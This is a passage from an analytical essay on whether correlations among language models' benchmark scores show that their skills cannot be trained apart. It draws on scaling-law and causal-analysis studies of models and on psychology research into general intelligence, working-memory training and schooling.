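### Size and data favour different skills

Two developers can spend the same compute very differently, one on a large model that reads relatively little and the other on a small model that reads a lot. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, asked whether the choice matters more for some skills than for others. They analysed 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, and found that four hidden skills were enough to describe the scores. To give each skill a clear meaning, they tied it to one benchmark. Each skill then follows the equation

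skill = family effect + b₁ log(size) + b₂ log(data) + b₃ log(size) log(data)

The family effect covers everything that a family's models share apart from size and amount of data. The last term allows size and data to reinforce each other, and it was mostly small. Each ratio in the table below is the data effect divided by the size effect. The last column gives the best split under the fitted equation for a budget of about 1.6 × 10²² operations.

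| Skill (benchmark) | Effect of size | Effect of data | Data ÷ size | Best split of the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 0.18 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 1.06 billion parameters, 2.52 trillion tokens |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 17.8 billion parameters, 0.15 trillion tokens |
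| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 17.8 billion parameters, 0.15 trillion tokens |

The ratio in the fourth column is about four times as large for mathematics as for common sense, and the standard errors are small enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. If size and data both worked only by raising a single factor, the ratio would be the same for every skill, because each skill's loading would cancel out.

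A developer with a fixed budget could use this difference to make a planned model favour mathematics or common sense, but only to a limited extent, because more size and more data each improve all four skills. The recommended splits are also extreme. Several are at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so they show which way to adjust the split but are not sensible designs.

Another problem with using the table as a guide to training is that the equation has no term for release date, and newer families tend to train on more tokens. If they also train on more mathematical text, an improvement that came from the content of the data will appear in the equation as an effect of its amount. Changing the content would still be a way to raise mathematics separately, but a different one from increasing the amount.

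The study is also relevant to what remained after Kearns's subtraction. Even after controlling for model size and amount of training data, families that are unusually good at logic and language tend to be unusually good at mathematics and common sense, with correlations between family effects above 0.5. Part of the positive manifold therefore comes from something that whole families share and that neither parameter nor token counts measure. Obvious candidates are better data, better engineering and practice on benchmark-style questions.

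### Later models are better at everything

Release date is a proxy for many of these hidden influences, because compute, algorithms and data all improve from year to year. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined how much of the factor is just this shared upward trend. He found that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance, but this comes from only 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. The weakest of these models dates from July 2023, and the strongest include the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

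For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date. The lines rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, and date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. He then analysed the residuals, which show how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its date. The residuals still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of their variance.

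Progress comes in bursts and slows as scores approach 100%, so a straight line describes it only crudely. Any shared improvement that the line misses stays in the residuals and keeps them correlated. Still, the result agrees with Kearns's. In both, subtracting one obvious cause of the general factor shrinks it noticeably but leaves most of it.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has been weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to developers specialising, since a time trend would have little effect within such a short period. But seven models per period are very few for this comparison. The first period is also about twice as long as the second, so its models probably cover a wider range of general ability, which would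 raise the share even if specialisation were the same. For the most recent period he gives 64%, from four models on four benchmarks, and he notes that four models are too few to test.

When Krakauer removed the first component from the five scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He infers that underneath the general factor, more of one capability "comes at the expense of another". If he is right, developers are already trading skills against each other.

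Arithmetic alone, however, produces almost exactly that average. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component. With equal weights, removing the component is the same as subtracting a model's average standardised score from each of its scores. What remains has to add up to zero for every model, so any model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. If the residuals are equally spread out, their average correlation is

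−1 / (p − 1)

where p is the number of tests. For five tests that is −0.25. For two tests it is always −1, even if both skills improve together in every model ever trained. The negative average therefore tells us nothing about trade-offs. (Subtracting size or date, as in the earlier analyses, does not force the residuals to cancel in this way.)

The individual pairs of tests differed widely from that average. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of +0.59, and two easier tests, of school arithmetic and short computer programs, had one of +0.53. The correlation between school arithmetic and GPQA Diamond was −0.80. This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning problems and others at routine ones. But the pattern isn't stable in such small samples. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was +0.92 in the first group of seven models and +0.13 in the second.

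### Controlling for the base model

Models of the same size and date can also resemble each other because they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard share a base model in this way. Mertens and colleagues matched 770 entries to 211 base models. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's strengths, so versions of a strong base model will tend to outscore versions of a weak one on every test, which alone would produce positive correlations between tests.

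Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analyzed the scores of more than 1,500 models from the leaderboard on six benchmarks. They controlled for the base model as a confounder, since it can make skills correlate even if none of them affects another. They then looked for causal relations among the hidden capabilities and found a chain of three. General problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

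An arrow from instruction following to mathematics in such a chain means that improving instruction following would also change mathematics, but improving mathematics directly would not change instruction following. On this account, a developer could train the last skill in the chain without changing the others, which would not be possible if a single factor controlled them all.

Jin and colleagues infer these relations from existing scores because retraining many models to check them would be extremely expensive. The inference needs several assumptions, including that every benchmark score is a linear combination of a few capabilities. Kearns's results give some reason to doubt this, since transforming the scores changed one dominant factor into three. Methods of this type also usually rule out causal loops, such as practice in mathematics improving general problem-solving, which then improves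 mathematics.

The analysis also requires that the base model be the only important confounder. Suppose some teams are better at fine-tuning and use good data for both instruction following and mathematics. Their models will be strong in both, and the teams' skill could look like an effect of one capability on the other.

Even when the assumptions hold, different sets of hidden factors may fit the data equally well. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) compares a new method with an earlier one from Jin and Syrgkanis, and notes that both can recover the factors and the arrows only up to an equivalence. Researchers then have to name the factors themselves. "Instruction following" is one such name, and the factor it labels might include other things that fine-tuning changes.

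The first arrow into mathematics implies that tuning a base model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics, and existing models provide a partial test. Cai and colleagues compared the Yi-1.5 base models with the chat versions their developer made from them. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions and perhaps slightly better at mathematics, with little difference in the other skills. An earlier study they cite found that instruction-tuned models were worse at reasoning.

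## Why can the same correlations fit opposite effects of training?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version, as in the Yi-1.5 case, shows what else changed when a developer changed one thing. Correlations across finished models can't replace that comparison. In the invented example below, the correlations before training are the same whether training on one skill raises a second skill, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

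### One population, three worlds

Suppose that each model's scores on two skills are sums of two terms:

skill 1 = c + u₁

skill 2 = c + u₂

Here c is what compute contributed to the model, the same amount for both skills. Everything else is in u₁ and u₂, which are independent of c and of each other. Across models, c has a variance of 9 and each u has a variance of 1. Each skill therefore has a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9, because they have only c in common. The correlation is 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9. With two tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%, of the variance.

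Suppose a developer trains one finished model on skill 1 until that skill gains 3 points. In world A, the training raises an ability that both skills depend on, so skill 2 also gains 3 points. In world B, skill 2 does not change. In world C, the training overwrites part of what the model used for skill 2, so skill 2 loses 1 point.

To write this down, let t be 1 for a model that has had the targeted training and 0 for any other:

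skill 1 = c + u₁ + 3t

skill 2 = c + u₂ + kt

The number k is 3 in world A, 0 in world B and −1 in world C. Before anyone intervenes, t is 0 for every model, so the last terms vanish and the three worlds have the same equations. They therefore have the same correlation, loadings and 95%. Collecting more untouched models would not help tell the worlds apart, because k has no effect on their scores.

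Real developers have already done plenty of targeted training, so k would have left a trace in their models' scores. If half the models, chosen at random, had received the training, the correlation would be 0.92 in world A, 0.81 in world B and 0.74 in world C. But an analyst who sees only the scores doesn't know how much the compute term varies. If its standard deviation were 5.9 instead of 3, the correlation in world C would also be 0.92. Real developers also don't choose at random which models get the training. Those who can afford extra training on one skill can usually afford it on the other, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

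### Observing a score and setting it

The three worlds differ in how compute and targeted training affect the two skills. In world A, compute raises a single ability, which raises both skills, and targeted training works by raising that same ability. In world B, compute improves each skill by a separate path, and targeted training affects only skill 1. In world C, compute again improves each skill by a separate path, but targeted training raises skill 1 and lowers skill 2.

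Suppose an untouched model scores 3 points above average on skill 1. In all three worlds, the best guess is that it scores 2.7 points above average on skill 2 (3 × 9/10), because a high score on skill 1 is a sign that the developer used a lot of compute, which also raised skill 2. If the developer instead produces the 3 points by targeted training, they are not a sign of extra compute. Statisticians who study causation write the expected skill 2 score of an untouched model that scores x on skill 1 as E(skill 2 | skill 1 = x), and the expected skill 2 score after training skill 1 to x as E(skill 2 | do(train skill 1 to x)). The scores of untouched models determine only the first.

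A correlation across people and the effect of a change within one person can even have opposite signs. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But forcing any one person to type faster leads to more errors.

An analyst who draws a causal arrow from compute or model size to ability is assuming that relationship, so the arrow doesn't settle which effect training has. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns calls model size an "upstream cause" of capabilities, but adds in a footnote that the statistical model does not allow causal inference.

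Low correlations also don't prove that skills can be trained apart. If every developer used the same compute, c would not vary and the correlation between the two skills would be zero. In world A, training on skill 1 would still raise skill 2 by 3 points.

The same reasoning applies to a distinction Krakauer draws in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A statistical factor might come from shared training data or from later models being better, while a mechanistic one would reflect something like the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. A feature that every model has can't explain why some models score higher than others. But it may still strongly affect transfer within a model, since it helps determine what training on one skill does to the rest of the network.

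### The claim as a matrix

A transfer matrix, T, makes "skills cannot be trained apart" precise. It has a row for each skill and a column for each kind of targeted training, and the entry T_ij is the change in skill i per unit of training aimed at skill j. Let one unit be the amount that raises the targeted skill by 1 point, and suppose that training on skill 2 affects skill 1 just as training on skill 1 affects skill 2. With the rows separated by semicolons, the matrices are

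world A: T = [1, 1; 1, 1]

world B: T = [1, 0; 0, 1]

world C: T = [1, −1/3; −1/3, 1]

If the developer applies a₁ units of training to skill 1 and a₂ units to skill 2, skill 1 changes by T₁₁a₁ + T₁₂a₂ and skill 2 by T₂₁a₁ + T₂₂a₂. In world A both changes equal a₁ + a₂, so the two skills always change by the same amount, and the matrix T has rank one. The matrices for worlds B and C have rank two, so some combination of training reaches any pair of gains. Even in world C, where training on one skill harms the other, a developer can raise skill 1 by 3 points and hold skill 2 steady with 3.375 units of training on skill 1 and 1.125 on skill 2. This takes more training than it would without the harm.

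For any number of skills, premise 3 of the argument, which says that training works only by changing one underlying ability, amounts to

T_ij = λ_i b_j

where λ_i is the loading of skill i and b_j is how much a unit of training aimed at skill j raises the ability. Every column is then a multiple of the same list of loadings, so the skills always gain in the same ratio. A transfer matrix could also have rank one with proportions that don't match the loadings. Skills would then be tied together, but the factor computed across models would give the wrong ratio of gains.

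The general factor has a similar formula. If one factor explains the correlations, the correlation between tests i and j is the product of their loadings on that factor, λ_i λ_j, so the columns of the correlation table are also in constant proportion, leaving out the diagonal. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed general intelligence in 1904, looked for this pattern in people's test scores. Inferring from a general factor that skills are inseparable assumes that the transfer matrix, the table of training effects, has the same pattern as the correlation table. In the worked example, one correlation table fits three different transfer matrices.

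A researcher could test the rank directly by training copies of one model on different skills, measuring every skill in each copy, and checking whether the columns of gains are proportional to one another. The matrix describes only modest amounts of training from a particular starting model, because gains shrink as scores approach the maximum. Measurement noise also gives almost any real matrix full rank, so the columns have to depart from proportionality by more than noise would produce.

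Even with a full-rank matrix, a developer may have no useful way to train the skills apart. The matrix [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] has rank two, but as long as the developer only adds training, skill 2 gains between 0.9 and 1.11 times as much as skill 1. To improve skill 1 while holding skill 2 steady, the developer would have to deliberately make the model worse at skill 2. How practical it is to train the skills apart depends on how much the columns differ in direction, and rank one is the extreme case in which they don't differ at all.

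Researchers can sometimes check for proportional effects without running the experiment. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) presents two tests that use a variable from outside the set of scores. If that variable affects the scores only through the factor, its association with each score should be proportional to that score's loading on the factor. One test needs at least three scores and estimates of their reliability, so it depends on assumptions such as independent errors. The other does not use reliability estimates.

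Burnell and colleagues found opposite correlations for instruction tuning, and Cai and colleagues found uneven effects of data and size. Both results look like failures of this condition, though both come from comparing existing models. Passing would be much weaker evidence than failing. When compute is the outside variable, the worked example passes in all three worlds, because compute raises both skills equally in each.

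### Three correlations between the same two skills

People who say that mathematics and coding "are correlated" may mean across different models, across checkpoints (saved versions of a single model at different stages of its training), or across copies of the same finished model that researchers have trained in different ways. The table gives all three correlations for the worked example. In that example, the checkpoints come from an ordinary pretraining run in which c rises steadily, and researchers give each copy of the finished model a random amount of training on each skill, chosen independently.

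| Data points | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different untouched models | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Checkpoints of one pretraining run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of one model, trained differently | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

If a model gets better at everything in its data mixture during training, its skills will rise together from checkpoint to checkpoint whether or not they depend on one another, just as a child's height and vocabulary do. Only comparing the copies can distinguish these two cases, because the researchers have varied the training on each skill separately.

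Even then, the correlation depends on the experiment's design. If every copy received the same total training, split between the two skills in different proportions, the correlation would be −1 in world B, even though training one skill there doesn't harm the other. Each skill's gain over an untrained copy is a safer guide.

### From differences between people to changes in one person

Psychologists met this problem with intelligence tests, because factor analysis of those tests also compares many individuals at one time. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, separate two readings of such an analysis. On the between-subject reading, differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores across a population. On the within-subject reading, Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. They think the between-subject reading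 is defensible, despite some difficulties, but does not imply the within-subject reading.

Their illustration is Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. General intelligence is a concept for explaining why some people answer more such questions than others, not one of the steps in answering them. Two people with the same score may have used different methods. Two language models could likewise reach the same score on a science exam, one by recalling facts and the other by working out the answers.

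Borsboom and colleagues also describe when findings about a population can be applied to an individual, using height as the example. Taller people can reach higher shelves, and one person can reach a higher shelf by putting on platform shoes. Differences in height between people have the same effect as changes in one person's height, so knowledge about one applies to the other. Borsboom and colleagues call a trait locally homogeneous when the same dimension describes both kinds of variation for every individual. They argue that this needs separate evidence, which even a thousand successful replications of the general-intelligence model in populations would not provide.

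Peter Molenaar and colleagues ran simulations in which each person followed a different factor model, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When they analysed the whole population at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, although most of the individuals had some other structure.

Weinberger argued in 2015 that every cause must act within individuals, so a purely between-subject cause makes no sense. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind statistical models that posit such causes. If Weinberger is right, the argument from the general factor is harder to defend, because calling the factor a cause is then a claim about individual models, and comparing scores between models does not test that claim.

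In a 2004 manifesto, Molenaar borrowed the physics term ergodicity for the condition under which findings about groups generalise to individuals. A process is ergodic when many individuals at one time show the same statistical pattern as one individual over a long time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that the process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every individual. In one of their invented examples, each person feels less anxious after a drink, but on any given evening the people who drank more are more anxious. A drink has the same effect on everyone, but people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are, and those differences are enough to violate homogeneity.

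Language models meet neither requirement. Training is meant to change a model's average score, so the process isn't stationary, and models of different sizes built from different data aren't homogeneous. Even with ergodicity, the correlations would show only that two skills move together over time within one model. Something else could be changing both, as in the pretraining run in the table, so researchers would still have to change one skill to see what happened to the other.

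### A general factor without a general ability

Worlds B and C still have a single shared cause, compute. A general factor can also appear when no single quantity of any kind affects all the tests. Godfrey Thomson showed this with dice during his dispute with Spearman. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, treated each die as an elementary factor and each test score as the sum of a particular set of dice. Two tests correlate when they have dice in common. If one test uses 20 dice, another uses 21, and five of these are the same dice, the correlation is

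5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244

Thomson arranged 145 dice among ten tests. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each and 36 were shared, each by at most five tests. He and his students threw the set 36 times, once for each member of an imaginary class of boys. They then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, on which a perfect result is 1, and the dice scored 1.04 on one version and 1.01 on a stricter one. Thomson also constructed a set of ten tests that did contain a general factor. The correlations in the two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

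Spearman objected to the experiment, and Thomson agreed that his arrangement wasn't random. But he replied that it, and many others like it, would still pass Spearman's test as proof of a general factor. He concluded only that these correlations could not settle whether general ability is real. *A gaggle of g's*, which is critical of Thomson's side of the dispute, describes how his theory later dropped the hand-made groups. In the mature theory, each test samples a large pool of elements called bonds, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. *Measuring mental capacity* finds this model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

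The worked example fits Thomson's scheme. If each skill is the sum of ten independent elements, each with a variance of 1, and the two skills share nine of them, their correlation is 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9, as before. A developer who adds 3 points to skill 1 by improving shared elements, perhaps careful reading and keeping track of intermediate results, also raises skill 2 by 3. If the 3 points come instead from the one element that only skill 1 uses, skill 2 does not change. World A and world B are then two ways of training the same model, and the amount of transfer depends on which elements the training improves.

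*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to sampling theory from the intelligence literature: some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, some apparently unrelated tests correlate more strongly than closely related ones, and brain damage can impair one ability and spare the rest. These facts make the theory less convincing as an account of human intelligence, but they don't affect the mathematical point that overlapping elements can produce a general factor.

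Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to develop. A better memory supports better problem-solving strategies, for instance, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. In their equations each ability grows until it levels off at

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

where x_i is the final level of ability i, K_i the level it would reach without help, and M_ij the help it gets from each other ability j. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities under two main sets of assumptions. In one, the K values correlated at 0.5 and the abilities didn't interact, which represents an ordinary general factor. In the other, the K values were uncorrelated and every ability helped every other with a weight of 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5 in both simulations, and a one-factor model fitted both.

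The same equation gives the transfer matrix. With 16 abilities and weights of 0.05, raising one K by 1 point eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. If training works by raising K, a 3-point gain in one ability raises each of the others by half a point. With a single underlying ability and equal loadings, they would all gain 3. The correlations stayed positive even when the researchers made about a fifth of the weights negative, so that some abilities directly held others back. A table of positive correlations can therefore include pairs of skills that interfere with each other.

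Mutualism fits language models only loosely, because their skills grow mainly from the data and compute that developers supply. But learning one skill quite plausibly helps a model learn others. If so, part of the general factor could come from transfer that is much weaker than premise 3 requires.

### What the correlation is good for

Correlations across models still help predict the scores of a model trained in the usual way. In the worked example, the typical error in predicting a model's skill 2 is about 3.2 points for someone who knows nothing about the model, and 1.4 for someone who knows its skill 1. After targeted training, the prediction can be much less accurate. If the training raises skill 1 by 3 points, the formula predicts a gain of 2.7 points on skill 2. On average, that is slightly too low in world A, 2.7 points too high in world B and 3.7 points too high in world C.

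A high correlation is also some evidence of transfer. As an invented example, suppose someone initially thinks the three worlds are equally likely, and expects a high correlation with probability 90% in world A and 60% in each of the others. Seeing a high correlation should raise their probability of world A from 33% to 43%. The shift should probably be smaller for language models, because their wide range of compute makes high correlations likely in all three worlds. Correlations that remain among models with similar compute, data and developers would be better evidence.

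In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell go further, claiming that analyses of differences between people give no information about individuals except under rare and strict conditions. That seems too strong. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers established that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. They argue that patterns across individuals limit which theories can be true, even when those patterns don't directly reveal the process inside any one individual. The positive manifold likewise limits which theories of language models can be true.

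Premise 3 would be true if every available kind of training changed a model's skills in the same proportions, much as different sources of heat all raise an object's temperature. A commenter called tailcalled compares general intelligence to temperature in the discussion under the blogger dynomight's essay *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021). Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and the warmer object behaves the same way whichever of them did it. General ability could likewise have many causes and still be real. The same commenter notes that practising for one test can raise a person's score on it without helping on others. The premise would be false if some kind of training had this effect on a model.

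Premise 3 can also hold because a developer's choices are limited. If a developer can choose only how much compute to use on a fixed recipe, the transfer matrix has one column, so its rank can't exceed one. Skills would then rise together in worlds B and C as well as in world A. If the developer can also choose how much mathematical text goes into the recipe, the matrix has a second column, and an experiment can show whether it is proportional to the first.

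## What happened when psychologists tested the same inference in people?

Spearman, who proposed the general factor in human intelligence, thought in 1927 that education strongly influences specific abilities but normally has little if any effect on general ability (quoted in Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*). Researchers have since tested this by following individuals over time, training them on particular tasks and measuring the effects of extra schooling.

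### One person on a hundred days

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, asked whether one person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day, just as people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. They gave 101 adults aged 20 to 31 the same nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, such as deciding whether two strings of digits match. Three measured memory for words, numbers and positions, and three measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. For each person, the researchers computed the correlations between tasks across days, then compared them with the correlations between the same tasks across people, using scores from before and after the daily sessions.

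The general factor was much weaker within a person than between people. The squares of the first principal component's nine weights sum to 1, so the weights themselves add up to 3 if they are equal and to less if they are uneven or negative. They added up to 2.93 for the correlations between people and to an average of 2.08 for those within a person. That average fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed each person's long-term trend, which probably came largely from practice. Steady improvement at everything produces positive correlations across days, as it does across a model's checkpoints.

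With the trend removed, perceptual speed had almost no connection with the general factor within people (a loading of −0.06, compared with 0.27 between people). For almost all the tasks, using the correlations between people to predict how an individual's scores would vary from day to day worked no better than guessing that person's own average.

Noise may explain part of the drop, because day-to-day changes are small and a hundred days of data give only rough estimates of weak correlations. But the loading of −0.06 comes from averaging all 101 people's correlation tables, which should cancel much of the noise.

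Some causes of differences between people can't vary within one person. Schmiedek and colleagues give gene variants as an example. Similarly, the number of parameters differs between language models but usually stays fixed while one model trains. Other causes vary within a person and may push abilities in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that on a stressful day, someone might keep up their effort on the tasks they like and reduce it on the others, though they had no data on motivation for each task to check this.

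These daily fluctuations are not the effects of training, which take an experiment to measure.

### Training one ability

Working memory is a good ability to train for this purpose because it had a loading of 1.00 on the general factor, both between and within people, in the study by Schmiedek and colleagues. If training raised scores only by raising general ability, people who improved at working-memory tasks should also improve at reasoning.

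*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined several meta-analyses of training experiments. Near transfer here means improvement on memory tests, and far transfer means improvement on tests of other abilities, such as reasoning, processing speed and language. The table gives the average advantage, in standard deviations, of people who trained their working memory over a control group. An active control group does another demanding activity, so its members may also expect to improve. The correction for publication bias adjusts for the greater likelihood that studies with positive results are published.

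| Studies included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Most of the near transfer remains after both checks, but almost none of the far transfer does. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the last figure is less than a fifth of a point. Sala and colleagues got the same result when they added training with video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise, although only three of the chess studies had active control groups.

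Even the near transfer may come from learning strategies that suit a family of similar tasks, rather than from better memory. Something like this seems to have happened to the participants who practised for a hundred days. Before training, their working memory, as measured by the practised tasks, correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning on a separate paper test, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards the correlation was 0.50 to 0.68, so the tasks had become poorer measures of reasoning. Either way, premise 3 fails for this kind of training, because scores on the trained tasks rose without a matching rise in general ability.

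Large trials of commercial-style brain training support the same conclusion. In *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen, Hampshire and colleagues, 2010), 11,430 people practised online for six weeks. They improved on every task they trained on, but the researchers found no transfer to untrained tasks, even closely related ones. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a trial with 103 healthy older adults, had the same result after three months. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) used data on 60,222 people and found that those who did brain training had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. That comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take up brain training.

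### Was the training too weak?

Researchers still disagree about the benefits of working-memory training, as Sala and Gobet acknowledge in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of 41 samples. A common objection is that the experiments were too limited to find far transfer. In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2015) argue that many programmes use only one or a few exercises and test few outcomes, and that studies are often small and sometimes too short. Their trial came from Lumos Labs, which sells brain training and so has a commercial interest in the result.

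They are right about the small samples. The typical group in the experiments that Sala and colleagues collected had about 20 people, while reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 175 per group. A single experiment that finds no far transfer is therefore weak evidence against it. But pooling the experiments largely solves this problem, and small samples don't explain why far transfer shrinks when the control group is active.

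The objection that the training was too short is harder to dismiss. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* found that transfer depended on the programme's duration, the total hours and which outcome tests were used, but the effect on reasoning was very small and only marginally significant. *Cognitive Training*, a sceptical review, warns that apparent differences between programmes may be sampling error. This evidence doesn't rule out broader gains from years of varied training than from weeks of narrow training.

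### What schooling raises

School provides years of varied training, and it raises scores on broad tests. Ritchie and colleagues describe a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Different areas adopted it at different times between 1955 and 1972, essentially at random, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay in school longer with those who did not. Using data on more than 100,000 men, they estimated that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* puts the usual estimate at 2 to 5 points a year and calls it a myth that general ability can't change.

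However, an IQ score combines many kinds of questions, so it can rise either because general ability has risen or because many separate skills have. Ritchie and colleagues tried to tell these apart with data on 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at age 11. At about age 70 they took ten tests, and the first factor accounted for about 43% of the variance. The researchers compared three models, all of which adjusted for intelligence at age 11:

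- Schooling affects the ten tests only through the general factor.
- Schooling affects the general factor and also some tests directly.
- Schooling affects tests only directly.

If schooling acted through the general factor, it would raise every test score in proportion to the test's loading, as premise 3 requires. The model with only direct effects fitted best. It scored 53,496 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity (lower is better), compared with 53,506 for the mixed model and 53,515 for the model with only a general effect. In the best model, schooling improved scores on seven of the tests, most of all on a test of remembering stories. It had no detectable effect on the other three, which all involve holding a short sequence in mind.

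The evidence for direct effects is suggestive but not decisive. The three models fit about equally well on the standard measures of absolute fit. When the researchers adjusted each test separately for the score at age 11, the direct model beat the mixed one by less than 2 points. Years of schooling were not randomly assigned. Participants took the ten tests more than half a century after leaving school, and a general benefit could have faded by then.

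*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that the result counts against schooling raising general ability if the general factor causes people's scores. The result is less surprising if the factor instead emerges from narrower abilities that help one another develop, as in the mutualism model. Schooling could then only act directly on the narrower abilities, though some of the benefit might spread from one to another.

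### Do gains follow the general factor?

Another way to find out what training raises is to compare the gains on different tests with the tests' loadings on the general factor. If training raises only general ability, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest loadings, and the correlation between loadings and gains should be +1. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) pooled 64 studies in which 26,990 people took the same IQ tests more than once. After correcting for measurement error and other distortions, they found a correlation of −1.06, which they interpreted as −1 because no correlation can be lower. This means that scores rose most on the tests that depended least on the general factor.

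Branwen (2014), in *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, quotes a later meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and colleagues. It covered eight studies of preschool programmes such as Head Start, with 602 participants, and found a correlation of −0.51 before corrections and −0.80 after. In both this analysis and the earlier one, they concluded that IQ scores had risen without any gain in general ability.

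This conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone. In the factor model z = λg + u, the gain on a test is λ times the gain in g, plus the gain in u. As an invented example, suppose that training raises g by 0.2 and raises each test's u by 0.5(1 − λ). The total gain is

0.2λ + 0.5(1 − λ) = 0.5 − 0.3λ

The gain falls in a straight line as the loading rises, so the correlation is exactly −1 even though general ability has increased. But a strong negative correlation does show that general ability can't be the only thing that changed, which contradicts premise 3.

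*Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) reviews other weaknesses of the method when it is used to compare groups of people. Earlier studies found that it can point to the general factor when that factor is not the main source of a difference, and can miss the factor when it is. According to Wicherts, researchers have also not formally studied how the method behaves when combined with corrections like those te Nijenhuis and colleagues use. The exact value of −1 therefore deserves little weight.

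A commenter on Branwen's post asks when such gains would stop being hollow, arguing that someone who had trained every component of an IQ test would be indistinguishable from a person who had that IQ all along. Another replies that nobody can train for every conceivable task. People disagree in a similar way about whether a language model's broad scores come from one ability or from training on everything at once.

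### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Studies of people show that training can raise one skill and leave most others unchanged, even when there is a general factor across individuals. We can't infer from them how much transfer to expect in a language model. A few weeks of practice probably change an adult's brain only slightly, whereas fine-tuning can adjust every parameter of a model. Fine-tuning could therefore produce more far transfer than psychologists find in people, or more damage to other skills.

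The experiments on people all start with someone who has already learned a great deal, so the closest comparison is with post-training. Developers can also train a new model from scratch on more mathematics and less of something else. This has no human equivalent, because nobody can raise the same person again from birth on a different curriculum. We therefore can't predict its effect from the failure of brain training to improve reasoning.

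A sample of several hundred models may also contain far fewer independent cases than a sample of several hundred people. People share school curricula, and relatives share genes, but nobody's brain starts as a copy of someone else's. Many open models, by contrast, start from the same base model. Developers also train many models on much of the same public text, often build a new model as a successor to an old one, and sometimes train one model on another's output.

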